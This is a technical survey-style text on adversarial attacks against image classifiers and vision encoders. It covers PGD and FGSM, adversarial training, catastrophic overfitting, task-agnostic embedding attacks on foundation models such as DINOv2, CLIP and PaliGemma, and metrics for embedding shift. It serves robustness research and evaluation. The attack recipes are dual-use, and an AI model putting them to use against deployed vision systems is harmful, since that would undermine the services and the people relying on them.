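Extra steps can strengthen an attack even when it already has enough to reach the edge of the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Almost every MNIST pixel is at 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction, so 40 steps are enough to cover the distance. Yet accuracy on their adversarially trained network fell from 93.2% with 40 steps to 91.8% with 100. Twenty restarts lowered it to 90.4% for the 40-step attack and 89.3% for the 100-step attack. Restarts helped more than longer runs here, but they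 required much more computation.

### Adversarial training and the 2017 experiments

Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack by treating attack and defence as two halves of one problem. They wrote the goal of robust training as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, the average runs over the data, and δ ranges over everything within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. Adversarial training follows this formula directly. For each batch of images, the programmer runs an attack against the current network and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the results.

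Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. It implies that if δ is the true worst case and the loss is smooth, the gradient of the loss at δ gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and the loss is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

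"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trains classifiers on PGD examples, a method that depends on PGD finding perturbations close to the worst case. The paper therefore examines the loss maxima that PGD reaches. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, PGD started from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the perturbations lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, at angles close to 90°. From these results, the paper conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

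The study covered few images, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that much higher isolated maxima could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. Two runs of PGD can also produce nearly equal losses from very different perturbations, which may move the embedding by different distances.

Their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 show how much a network's apparent robustness depends on the attack. The table lists accuracy for three copies of the same wide network that differ only in their training images.

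| Training images | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training against PGD lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes PGD training as the de facto standard.

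### When one step is enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that FGSM is certain to find the best perturbation if the gradient is constant everywhere within the budget. It is enough for the signs of its entries to be constant, because each pixel then has the same best direction everywhere. In the two-pixel example, the second entry of the gradient changes sign once the first pixel has risen by more than 2 levels, so FGSM finds the best perturbation with a budget of 1 level but fails completely with a budget of 8.

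Real networks show the same pattern. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, computed the cosine similarity between FGSM and 7-step PGD perturbations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They used a vision transformer that was already robust and budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The similarity was still high at 4/255 and 8/255, but it fell as the budget grew, and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD. Each budget had its own FGSM-trained head, however, so the trend reflects changes in the model as well as in the attack.

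FGSM is much weaker than PGD on networks with no adversarial training. In the table above, the ordinary network still classified 32.7% of images correctly under FGSM, but only 4.1% under seven steps of PGD. Giving FGSM a larger budget does not close this gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that FGSM's error rate on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, while repeated steps towards the least likely class fooled the network on more than 99% of images.

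The difference between the two kinds of network fits the measurements of Sotoudeh and Thakur, who found that adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the image. A single step is therefore a better approximation for a robust network. FGSM still overestimates such a network's robustness, since accuracy drops from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. FGSM is useful for quickly checking that the gradients and pixel scales are correct, but a reported result should come from PGD.

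### Overfitting to a one-step attack

The middle row of the table shows a different failure. The network trained on FGSM images had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its accuracy on clean images, but 0% under PGD. Testing it only with FGSM would have made it seem almost perfectly robust.

Early work could easily miss that a network trained on one-step attacks may remain vulnerable to iterative ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which reduced its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they reported its robustness only against FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues later applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. At a budget of 16 grey levels, it raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but under the iterative version only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

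"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" found that networks trained on FGSM images could be more accurate on those images than on clean ones, an effect it called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the resulting change is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack was iterative or didn't use the correct label. The paper recommended using the network's predicted label instead of the correct one when testing with one-step attacks.

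In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the sudden loss of robustness "catastrophic overfitting" and proposed starting each FGSM step from a random point as a remedy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM training from the clean image ended with 0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Random starts raised accuracy to 44%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0%. Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts helped by exposing the network to more varied perturbations than plain FGSM, which produces only perturbations at the corners of the permitted region.

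Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by training with PGD but forcing every perturbation to a corner. The resulting network had 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% from ordinary PGD training, so variety did not seem to matter. They proposed that random starts work by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. With the settings that Wong and colleagues recommended, the typical perturbation has the same L2 length as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with random starts, when they stopped both runs before any collapse. Random starts also only extended the range of budgets that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

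The collapse is abrupt. In one reported run, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the twenty-third pass through the data, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM had approximated PGD well for most of the run, and the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss before the collapse.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer approximated PGD. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a running average, which had stayed robust, to those of the collapsed network. Along the way, the training loss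 varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Ordinary training therefore has almost no signal to move the weights back.

A weak version of PGD can also miss the collapse. When Pan tested a collapsing network with three steps of 2/255, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%. Pan attributes the result to gradient masking, in which the gradients near the image no longer lead to the adversarial examples that exist. Three such steps also cover only 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255, but this is probably not the main reason, since full-size FGSM steps failed too.

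Researchers are still looking for ways to keep the speed of one-step training. *SORA* (2026) lists remedies that include adding noise to the attack and adapting its step size during training. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. Combined with extra loss terms that keep the scores for clean and attacked images close, this reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, in about half the training time. None of the four runs collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out frequent failures. The reset did not fix plain FGSM training.

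Starting from a robust network also helps. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned robust transformers on new datasets with FGSM and saw no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Compared with PGD fine-tuning, their main model lost an average of 0.39 and 1.39 points of robust accuracy at these budgets but took a quarter of the time. Overfitting began at 12/255 when they updated every weight, but did not appear even at 32/255 when they froze the encoder and trained only the head. They suspect that the frozen features prevent the network from reaching the collapsed state. If so, the damage occurs mainly in the encoder, and an encoder trained on FGSM images should be tested with PGD before a small embedding shift under FGSM is taken as a sign of robustness.

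## Attacking the embedding instead of the label

The attacks described so far are label attacks, which search for the perturbation that raises the classification loss most. A researcher can measure how far a label attack moves the embedding, but that distance may be well below the largest one the perturbation budget allows. An embedding attack instead searches for the perturbation that maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings.

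### A label attack can miss the largest shift

Suppose an image has two pixels and the encoder is linear:

h = Jx, with J = [[1, 1], [3, −3]]

J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel value. The first entry of the embedding is x₁ + x₂, and the second is 3x₁ − 3x₂. The head uses only the first entry as its score and assigns class A if that score exceeds 0.8. An image with pixel values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4 has the embedding (0.9, 0.3), so the head assigns it class A. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1.

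| Perturbation | Embedding | Embedding shift | Class score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.3) | 0 | 0.9 | A |
| (−0.1, −0.1), from FGSM on the label | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.7 | not A |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.9 | A |

An FGSM attack on the label lowers both pixels, because the score rises with each. This changes the label but moves the embedding by only 0.2. Raising the first pixel and lowering the second moves the embedding by 0.6 and leaves the score unchanged.

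PGD on the label would do no better here, because the gradient of the score is (1, 1) everywhere. Even with more steps or restarts, it would not search for the largest embedding shift.

With a linear encoder and an L∞ budget, the largest shift occurs at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel changes by the full ε. With two pixels, the region has four corners, which give shifts of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, so the maximum is 0.6. For a CIFAR-10 image, the region has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to check one by one, so an embedding attack also needs gradients.

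The same effect can occur in real classifiers. AlexNet's head turns 4,096 activations into 1,000 scores, so the embedding can move in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score. A label attack will usually move the embedding in some of these directions too, but only as a side effect.

### FGSM and PGD without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska adapt both attacks by replacing the classification loss with a distance d between embeddings. An untargeted embedding attack moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started. A targeted one moves it as close as possible to the embedding of a chosen image t. The one-step versions are:

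untargeted: x′ = clip(x + α sign(∇ₓ d(h(x), h(x + η))))

targeted: x′ = clip(x − α sign(∇ₓ d(h(x), h(t))))

Here α is the step size, η is a small offset, and clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The PGD versions start from a random point x′ within the budget and repeat:

untargeted: x′ ← clip(Π[x′ + α sign(∇ d(h(x′), h(x)))])

targeted: x′ ← clip(Π[x′ − α sign(∇ d(h(x′), h(t)))])

The gradient is now taken at x′, and Π is the projection back into the budget. Neither version requires a label or a head.

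The untargeted attack needs the offset or the random start because it cannot begin at the clean image. For the squared Euclidean distance, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is

∇ ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² = 2Jᵀ(h(x + δ) − h(x))

where J is the Jacobian at x + δ and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. At δ = 0 the two embeddings are equal, so every entry of the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, and the attack would stay at the clean image however many steps it took. The unsquared distance has no defined gradient at that point, and software may return either zero or an error value. A targeted attack avoids the problem because the clean image and the target have different embeddings from the start.

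In the one-step version, the program must also hold h(x + η) constant while it computes the gradient. Otherwise it treats both embeddings as changing together, and for a linear encoder the gradient is again zero.

The starting point can also determine which perturbation the attack finds. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the squared distance is 2(10δ₁ − 8δ₂, 10δ₂ − 8δ₁). At a start of (0.02, 0.01), the gradient is (0.24, −0.12), and PGD moves to (0.1, −0.1), where the shift is 0.6. At (0.02, 0.019), both entries are positive, so PGD moves to (0.1, 0.1) and stays there, where the shift is 0.2. One random start in ten ends at the smaller shift. With three independent starts, all three end there in only one run in a thousand, so restarts are as useful for embedding attacks as for label attacks.

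### Imitating another image

The targeted idea is older than these formulas. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a "source" image and a "guide" image from another class, and altered the source until its embedding imitated the guide's. They solved

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(g)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than 10/255

where x is the source and g is the guide. Their optimiser was a version of L-BFGS that respects a limit on each pixel. As Wiyatno and colleagues point out, the method requires a target image and a chosen layer instead of a target label.

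Attacking the embedding also changed the labels. Sabour and colleagues attacked the 4,096-entry embedding of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, using 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. None of the attacked images kept the source's class, and 95 received the guide's. On several other networks, between 97% and 100% received the guide's class. In CaffeNet, the attack cut the average distance to the guide to 12% of its original value when pixel changes were limited to 10 grey levels, and to 32% when the limit was 5. At the second convolutional layer, much closer to the input, the distance only fell to 66% with the larger limit.

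The imitations also resembled the embeddings of ordinary pictures. In 71% of the CaffeNet cases, the attacked image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. A detector that looks for unusual embeddings would therefore have trouble detecting them.

Sabour and colleagues compared their embedding attack with the label attack of Szegedy and colleagues by checking which units in CaffeNet's embedding were active (above zero). Of the units active for at least one of the source and attacked images, 39% were active for both after the label attack and 12% after the embedding attack. This result supports the conclusion from the two-pixel example in a real network, but the label attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its smaller changes may explain some of the difference.

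They also tried replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image, but the distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its original value. Imitating the guide therefore depends heavily on recomputing the gradient at each step. In the supplement, they also tried a one-step attack, essentially the targeted FGSM above, and its embeddings fitted in less well among those of ordinary images near the guide.

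It is less clear what successful imitation reveals about training, because an untrained CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights could be attacked just as well, with the distance again falling to 12%. Sabour and colleagues suggested that the network's structure may be partly responsible. The method also failed on some handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures unless they allowed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

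### A private head on a public encoder

An attacker can use imitation to fool a private classifier built on a public encoder. The classifier's head computes its scores from the embedding alone, so two images with identical embeddings receive identical scores from any head, and the attacker doesn't need to query it. In practice the embeddings match only approximately, so success depends on where the private head's decision boundaries lie.

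Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured how often this works on pairs of cat and dog photographs. They perturbed each picture to move its embedding towards the other's, then classified the results with a linear head that the attack had not used. On MoCo v2, an encoder trained without labels, the attack fooled the head 34% of the time after 3 steps, 63% after 10 and 76% after 50. Across nine encoders with no adversarial training, the 50-step success rate ranged from 76% to 91%.

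Adversarial fine-tuning helped less than the results of short attacks suggest. Three fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 had 3-step success rates between 15% and 19%, about half the original model's rate. After 50 steps, the rates rose to between 72% and 76%, though the successful perturbations were more visible and sometimes resembled features of the target animal. Fine-tuning MoCo v3, a transformer, raised the 50-step success rate of impersonation from 90% to about 95%.

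These rates show that the threat is real, but not how serious it is at the usual budgets. The paper's example images use ε = 0.10, or 25.5 grey levels, which is more than six times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

An attacker who only wants the private system to fail can push the embedding away from its starting point instead of toward a target. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, whose images are meant to disrupt any classifier built on the encoder, even after fine-tuning.

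### Task-agnostic attacks on foundation models

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of untargeted embedding attacks in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They call the attacks "task-agnostic" because the attacks use no information about the head or its task. They tested 18 vision foundation models (encoders that people reuse for many purposes) with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters.

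Their attack minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings after subtracting the average embedding μ of a set of training images:

minimise cos(h(x + δ) − μ, h(x) − μ)

Subtracting the average embedding matters when all of an encoder's embeddings lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. In practice, the subtraction made the attack only slightly stronger, reducing accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% on one encoder and by half a percentage point or less on the other three tested.

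The attack ran for 50 steps with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Pulfer and colleagues also set a target signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 grey levels, to compare attacks fairly. The published pseudocode starts at the clean image, where the gradient of the cosine similarity is zero, so the actual program must rely on rounding errors or an offset that the pseudocode omits to start changing the image.

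The encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and produce one vector for each patch (a patch token) and one for the whole image (the class token). The table gives results for a small DINOv2 encoder with separate heads for classification and segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. The segmentation score measures how closely the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and a perfect score is 100.

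| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Embedding attack on the class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Embedding attack on the patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Embedding attack on both | 2.0% | 13.3 |
| Task-specific attack on classification | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Task-specific attack on segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Each task-specific attack did the most damage to its own task, but the patch-token attack came close on both without using either task's head. Pulfer and colleagues report an attack's damage as a percentage of the damage done by the task-specific attack. For example, the class-token attack lowered the segmentation score by 62.2 points, which is 86% of the 72.2-point drop caused by the segmentation attack. The patch-token attack reached 97% for segmentation and 100% for classification. On a larger DINOv2 encoder it reached 102% for segmentation,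 so the segmentation attack cannot have found the worst perturbation there.

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks carry over poorly to other tasks. The segmentation attack supports this, since it left 40.6% of classifications correct. The classification attack supports it less clearly, because it damaged segmentation about as much as the class-token attack did. Their example pictures suggest that this is because the classification attack changed the classes assigned to objects, though it hardly changed their outlines. A well-drawn region with the wrong class still lowers the segmentation score.

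A larger shift in the embedding does not always cause a larger drop in accuracy. In a separate comparison on the same encoder, the class-token attack nearly reversed the class token, to a cosine similarity of −0.8 with the original, and reduced accuracy to 7.5%. The patch-token attack shifted the class token much less, to −0.3, but reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The classification head probably also uses the patch tokens, and measuring only the class token would miss changes in them.

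The attacks also disrupted systems with different kinds of output. The small DINOv2 encoder's score for retrieving other photographs of the same building fell from 82.1 to 0.6. CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet test set fell from 56% to 0.03%. PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, saw its score on open-ended questions fall from 77% to 42%, even though the attack used only its image encoder, not its much larger language model.

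Changing the encoder offers more protection than changing the head. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the public DINOv2 encoder and tested the images on fine-tuned copies. Accuracy under attack was 10.4% with LoRA, which trains small additions to the network, and 92.4% when all the weights were fine-tuned, so these attacks survive only some kinds of fine-tuning. Images computed on one encoder also often failed against unrelated encoders. Even with a larger perturbation, PGD on the iBOT encoder left accuracy at 0.1% on iBOT but 85.5% on DINOv2.

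Flipping an image can also undo most of the effect of a plain PGD perturbation. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used an embedding attack at 3/255 to cut DINOv2's retrieval score from 84.5 to 0.5. Flipping the attacked images left to right restored the score to 82.0. Against an attack that averages gradients over many transformed copies of the image, flipping restored it to only 4.0. Blurring restored it to 75.0, but the attack in that test was not designed to withstand blurring. Measurements of embedding shift should therefore use the same preprocessing as the system under study, and the attack should take that preprocessing into account.

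### Which attack to report

The three objectives measure different things:

| Attack | What it maximises or minimises | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Label attack | Maximises the classification loss | Whether a change within the budget can make this head wrong |
| Untargeted embedding attack | Maximises distance from the clean embedding | How far the embedding can move in any direction |
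| Targeted embedding attack | Minimises distance to another image's embedding | How closely this image can imitate that one |

"The embedding shift under PGD at ε = 0.1" is ambiguous on its own because the shift depends on the attack's objective. For the two-pixel encoder, it could be 0.2 or 0.6. Every attack gives only a lower bound on the largest possible shift, because a better attack might find a larger one. A small shift under a label attack is particularly weak evidence that an encoder is stable, since the attack is not designed to maximize the shift.

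Conversely, an embedding attack that fails to change labels does not show that a classifier is robust. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1) produces the largest embedding shift but leaves the label unchanged. Similarly, the fine-tuned DINO encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested withstood an embedding attack far better than a PGD attack on the labels.

An attack that optimizes one distance may do poorly when scored by another. For example, doubling the length of an embedding gives a large Euclidean shift but leaves the cosine similarity at 1. The result of a targeted attack also depends on the target, since some images are easier to imitate than others. A usable description of an attack might be "untargeted 50-step PGD on the Euclidean distance between class tokens, with random starts and an L∞ budget of 4/255". For a targeted attack, it should also include how the researcher chose the target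 images.

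## Measuring how far one image's embedding moves

To compute the embedding shift, a researcher runs the encoder on the original and perturbed images and subtracts one embedding from the other. The size of the shift depends on which layer supplies the embedding and how the researcher measures distance. Interpreting it requires comparing it with a typical distance between embeddings and with the shift caused by random noise.

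### Choosing the layer

Early layers respond to small details such as edges and patches of colour, so a shift there mostly reflects the change to the pixels. The class scores, which are the network's final output, are useful for studying one classifier, but they depend on its head. Most researchers who want to describe the encoder itself use the penultimate layer, which feeds the head, because a new head usually takes the same input.

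The term "penultimate layer" doesn't fully specify which vector is the embedding. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) lists the vector used for each encoder. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network that ends with a grid of activations, it is the 2,048-entry average over the grid. For a small vision transformer, it is the 384-entry class token after the final normalisation step. For CLIP, it is the 512-entry image embedding before scaling to length 1.

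For the small DINOv2 encoder, Szymkowiak and colleagues used two embeddings, the class token alone and the full 1,920-entry input to the head, which combines four class tokens with the average patch token. They warn that their curves for the two refer to different embeddings. The head's actual input is the better choice for studying a particular classifier. Pulfer and colleagues' patch-token attack, described earlier, moved the class token less than their class-token attack did but damaged classification more.

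Averaging the patch tokens can completely hide a change. Suppose an image has two patches with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attack swaps them. The pooled embedding stays at (0.5, 0.5), although each patch's token has turned by 90 degrees. The attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, compares each patch token with its own clean version. This is the better measure for tasks that depend on position, such as segmentation, but the pooled shift is enough for a head that uses only the average.

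### Euclidean and cosine distance

For two embeddings u and v, the usual distances are

Euclidean distance = ‖u − v‖

cosine distance = 1 − cos(u, v), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors, not on their lengths. If a perturbation moves an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 and the cosine distance is 0. If it moves the embedding to (4, 3) instead, the Euclidean distance falls to 1.41 but the cosine distance rises to 0.04, so the two measures rank the perturbations in opposite orders.

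The better distance measure depends on how the head uses the embedding. CLIP's text-based head compares directions, so a change in length alone cannot affect its answer, and cosine distance is appropriate. A linear head also uses length. Doubling the embedding doubles each score apart from its constant term, and this changes the classifier's confidence and sometimes its label.

If both embeddings have length 1, either distance can be computed from the other. Expanding the square gives

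‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

| Cosine | Angle | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.01 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.1 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 1.414 |
| −1 | 180° | 2 | 2 |

In work on everyday edits such as JPEG compression, Liu and colleagues proved the matching result for a whole set of edited images. They score an encoder on a picture using the two edited versions whose embeddings are farthest apart. The Euclidean score is half the distance between those embeddings, and the cosine score is half their cosine distance. For embeddings of length 1, the Euclidean score is the square root of the cosine score. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a Euclidean score of 0.224 and a cosine score of 0.05. Because either score determines the other, they left the Euclidean results out of their experiments.

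It is easy to leave out the square root when calculating Euclidean distance from cosine similarity. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the Euclidean distance as 2(1 − cos), which is the squared distance. At a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance is 0.2 and the distance is 0.447.

The equivalence between cosine and Euclidean distance applies to single pairs and to worst cases, but not to averages. Suppose an attack on two images produces cosine distances of 0.10 and 0.10 in encoder A, and 0 and 0.22 in encoder B. Encoder B has the larger average, 0.11 against 0.10. The Euclidean distances are 0.447 and 0.447 in A, and 0 and 0.663 in B, so A has the larger average, 0.447 against 0.332. A paper that compares encoders by their average shift should therefore state which distance it uses, even when every embedding has length 1.

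### Dividing by a typical distance

A Euclidean shift has no natural unit. If a programmer doubles every activation in the embedding and halves every weight in the head, the class scores stay exactly the same, but every Euclidean distance between embeddings doubles. Dividing by a typical distance between clean images cancels this effect:

normalised shift = ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ / D

D is the mean or median distance between the embeddings of different clean images, measured in the same network, at the same layer and with the same distance metric as the shift. A normalised shift of 0.1 means the attack moved the embedding a tenth of this typical distance. A normalised shift of 1 means the perturbed image's embedding is as far from the original's as a different image's typically is. Estimating D doesn't require many images, since 1,000 images provide 499,500 pairs.

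Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, divide the mean shift by the median distance between the embeddings of clean images. They trained small networks on MNIST and measured the 64 activations before the head. This median distance averaged 31.0 in the networks with ordinary training and 23.1 in those trained on FGSM images at a budget of 16/255. FGSM at that budget moved embeddings in the adversarially trained networks by 3.36 on average, for a normalised shift of 0.145. Dividing 3.36 by 31.0 instead would give only 0.108, so comparing raw distances would make the adversarially trained networks look more stable than they are.

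Ismalej and colleagues, however, base their main figures on embeddings reduced to three dimensions with M-PHATE, which builds a graph that links each clean image to its perturbed version. Those links may affect how far apart the pair ends up. The distances between the original 64-entry embeddings, which they list in an appendix, are easier to interpret.

An older method, which needs no other images, comes from Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017). *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* divides the shift at each layer by the size of the clean image's own activations. This also cancels the effect of doubling, but it can be misleading when all the embeddings lie far from zero. Suppose two clean images have embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), and an attack moves the first exactly onto the second. The shift is 2, which is only about 20% of the clean embedding's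 length, even though the head now receives the same embedding as it would for the other image. The normalised shift, which divides by the distance between the two clean embeddings, is 1.

### Shared offsets and centring

Such shared offsets are common. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and compared every pair. The average cosine was 0.56 in a ResNet-18 and 0.47 in a CLIP vision transformer, and no pair in either network had a negative cosine. They call this the cone effect because the embeddings occupy a narrow cone. It appears even without training, as the average cosine was 0.99 in a ResNet with random weights.

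If the embeddings have length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of the average embedding. An average cosine of 0.47 therefore means that the average embedding has a length of about 0.69, whereas embeddings spread evenly in all directions would average to zero.

The same cosine between a clean and a perturbed image can therefore mean different things in different encoders. In the untrained ResNet, two different photographs typically have a cosine of 0.99, so an attack that produces a cosine of 0.99 has moved the embedding about as far as switching to another photograph would. Dividing the cosine distance by its typical value between clean images corrects for this. The resulting normalised cosine shift is 0.01/0.01 = 1 in the untrained ResNet. In the CLIP encoder, a perturbed image with a cosine of 0.9 to the original has a normalised cosine shift of 0.1/0.53, or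 about 0.19.

Another remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average clean embedding μ from each embedding before comparing them, as Pulfer and colleagues did. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that this reduced the average cosine between different images from about 0.3 to zero. The 0.3 differs from the 0.47 above, although both come from CLIP encoders and MS-COCO photographs, so researchers should measure this average for the encoder they are using. Centring does not change Euclidean distance, because μ cancels in the subtraction.

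Centring can exaggerate the shift when an image's embedding is close to the average. If the centred embedding is (1, 0), a shift of 0.1 to (1, 0.1) lowers the cosine only to 0.995, but if it is (0.1, 0), the same shift lowers the cosine to 0.71. According to *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), images of common scenes tend to have embeddings near the average. Without centring, these embeddings have a high cosine with almost everything, which makes movement hard to detect. The normalised Euclidean shift avoids both this problem and the exaggeration from centring, so it is a good default unless the head uses only direction.

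### Random noise as a baseline

A large embedding shift may only show that the encoder is sensitive to any disturbance. To check, researchers add random noise of the same size as the attack and measure the shift again. If the attack produces a normalised shift of 0.60 and noise produces 0.05, most of the movement comes from the attacker's choice of direction. If noise produces 0.50, that choice adds little. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* uses Gaussian noise for this comparison, on the grounds that greater damage under PGD does not by itself establish a weakness specific to attacks.

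Random noise can match the size of an attack in one norm but not in another. An unclipped FGSM perturbation changes every pixel value by exactly ε. Gaussian noise with the same L2 size changes some values in a 224×224 image by about 5ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε stays within the L∞ limit, but has about 58% of FGSM's L2 size. Changing each value by +ε or −ε at random matches FGSM in L∞, L2 and L1. PGD doesn't always change every value by the full ε, so one can match it by keeping the size of each change and randomising only its sign.

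Clipping can make the baseline noise and the adversarial perturbation differ in size, so the researcher should compare their sizes after clipping. In the MNIST experiments of Ismalej and colleagues, an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 would have an L2 size of 0.88 if every pixel changed by the full amount, but the average after clipping was 0.67. Another attack with the same L∞ budget kept the gradient's proportions instead of its signs. Its perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.16, so noise of one fixed size could not be a fair baseline for both attacks.

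Estimating the noise shift from the encoder's Jacobian is inaccurate at practical perturbation sizes, though it would be quicker. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared the Jacobian's predictions with the actual shifts in seven trained encoders. For equal perturbation sizes, the Jacobian predicts that an embedding will move about 130 to 220 times farther along the image's most sensitive direction than along a random one. With a typical pixel change of 1.2 grey levels, the embedding moved at most 18% of the predicted distance along the sensitive direction, and about 2% in CLIP. (These percentages are square roots of the published ratios, which use squared distances.) Along random directions, embeddings moved farther than predicted for smaller changes, up to 2.8 times the predicted distance in CLIP, and less far than predicted once the change exceeded roughly 4 to 20 grey levels.

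The error can be especially large in adversarially trained networks. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined a series of ResNet-50 networks trained at increasing L2 budgets. Across the series, the predicted shift under tiny random noise fell by a factor of about 41, though some of that fall may come from a change in the overall scale of the embeddings, since the shifts are raw distances. But in the network with the largest budget, noise of 37 grey levels moved the embedding about 26 times farther than predicted. Testing that network only with very faint noise would make it seem much more stable under stronger noise than it is.

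### Combining the results for many images

The mean, median and maximum shift can differ widely for the same attack. If nine images have a normalised shift of 0.1 and a tenth has a shift of 1.9, the median is 0.1, the mean is 0.28 and the maximum is 1.9. The median describes the typical image, while the maximum shows the encoder's worst failure in the test set. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of images tested, so it is only comparable between test sets of the same size. Quantiles, which the next section covers, are less sensitive to the number of images.

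Researchers can also measure the worst case for each image by keeping the largest shift across an attack's restarts. The noise baseline should then have the same number of random draws, because otherwise the attack would have an advantage just from having more attempts.

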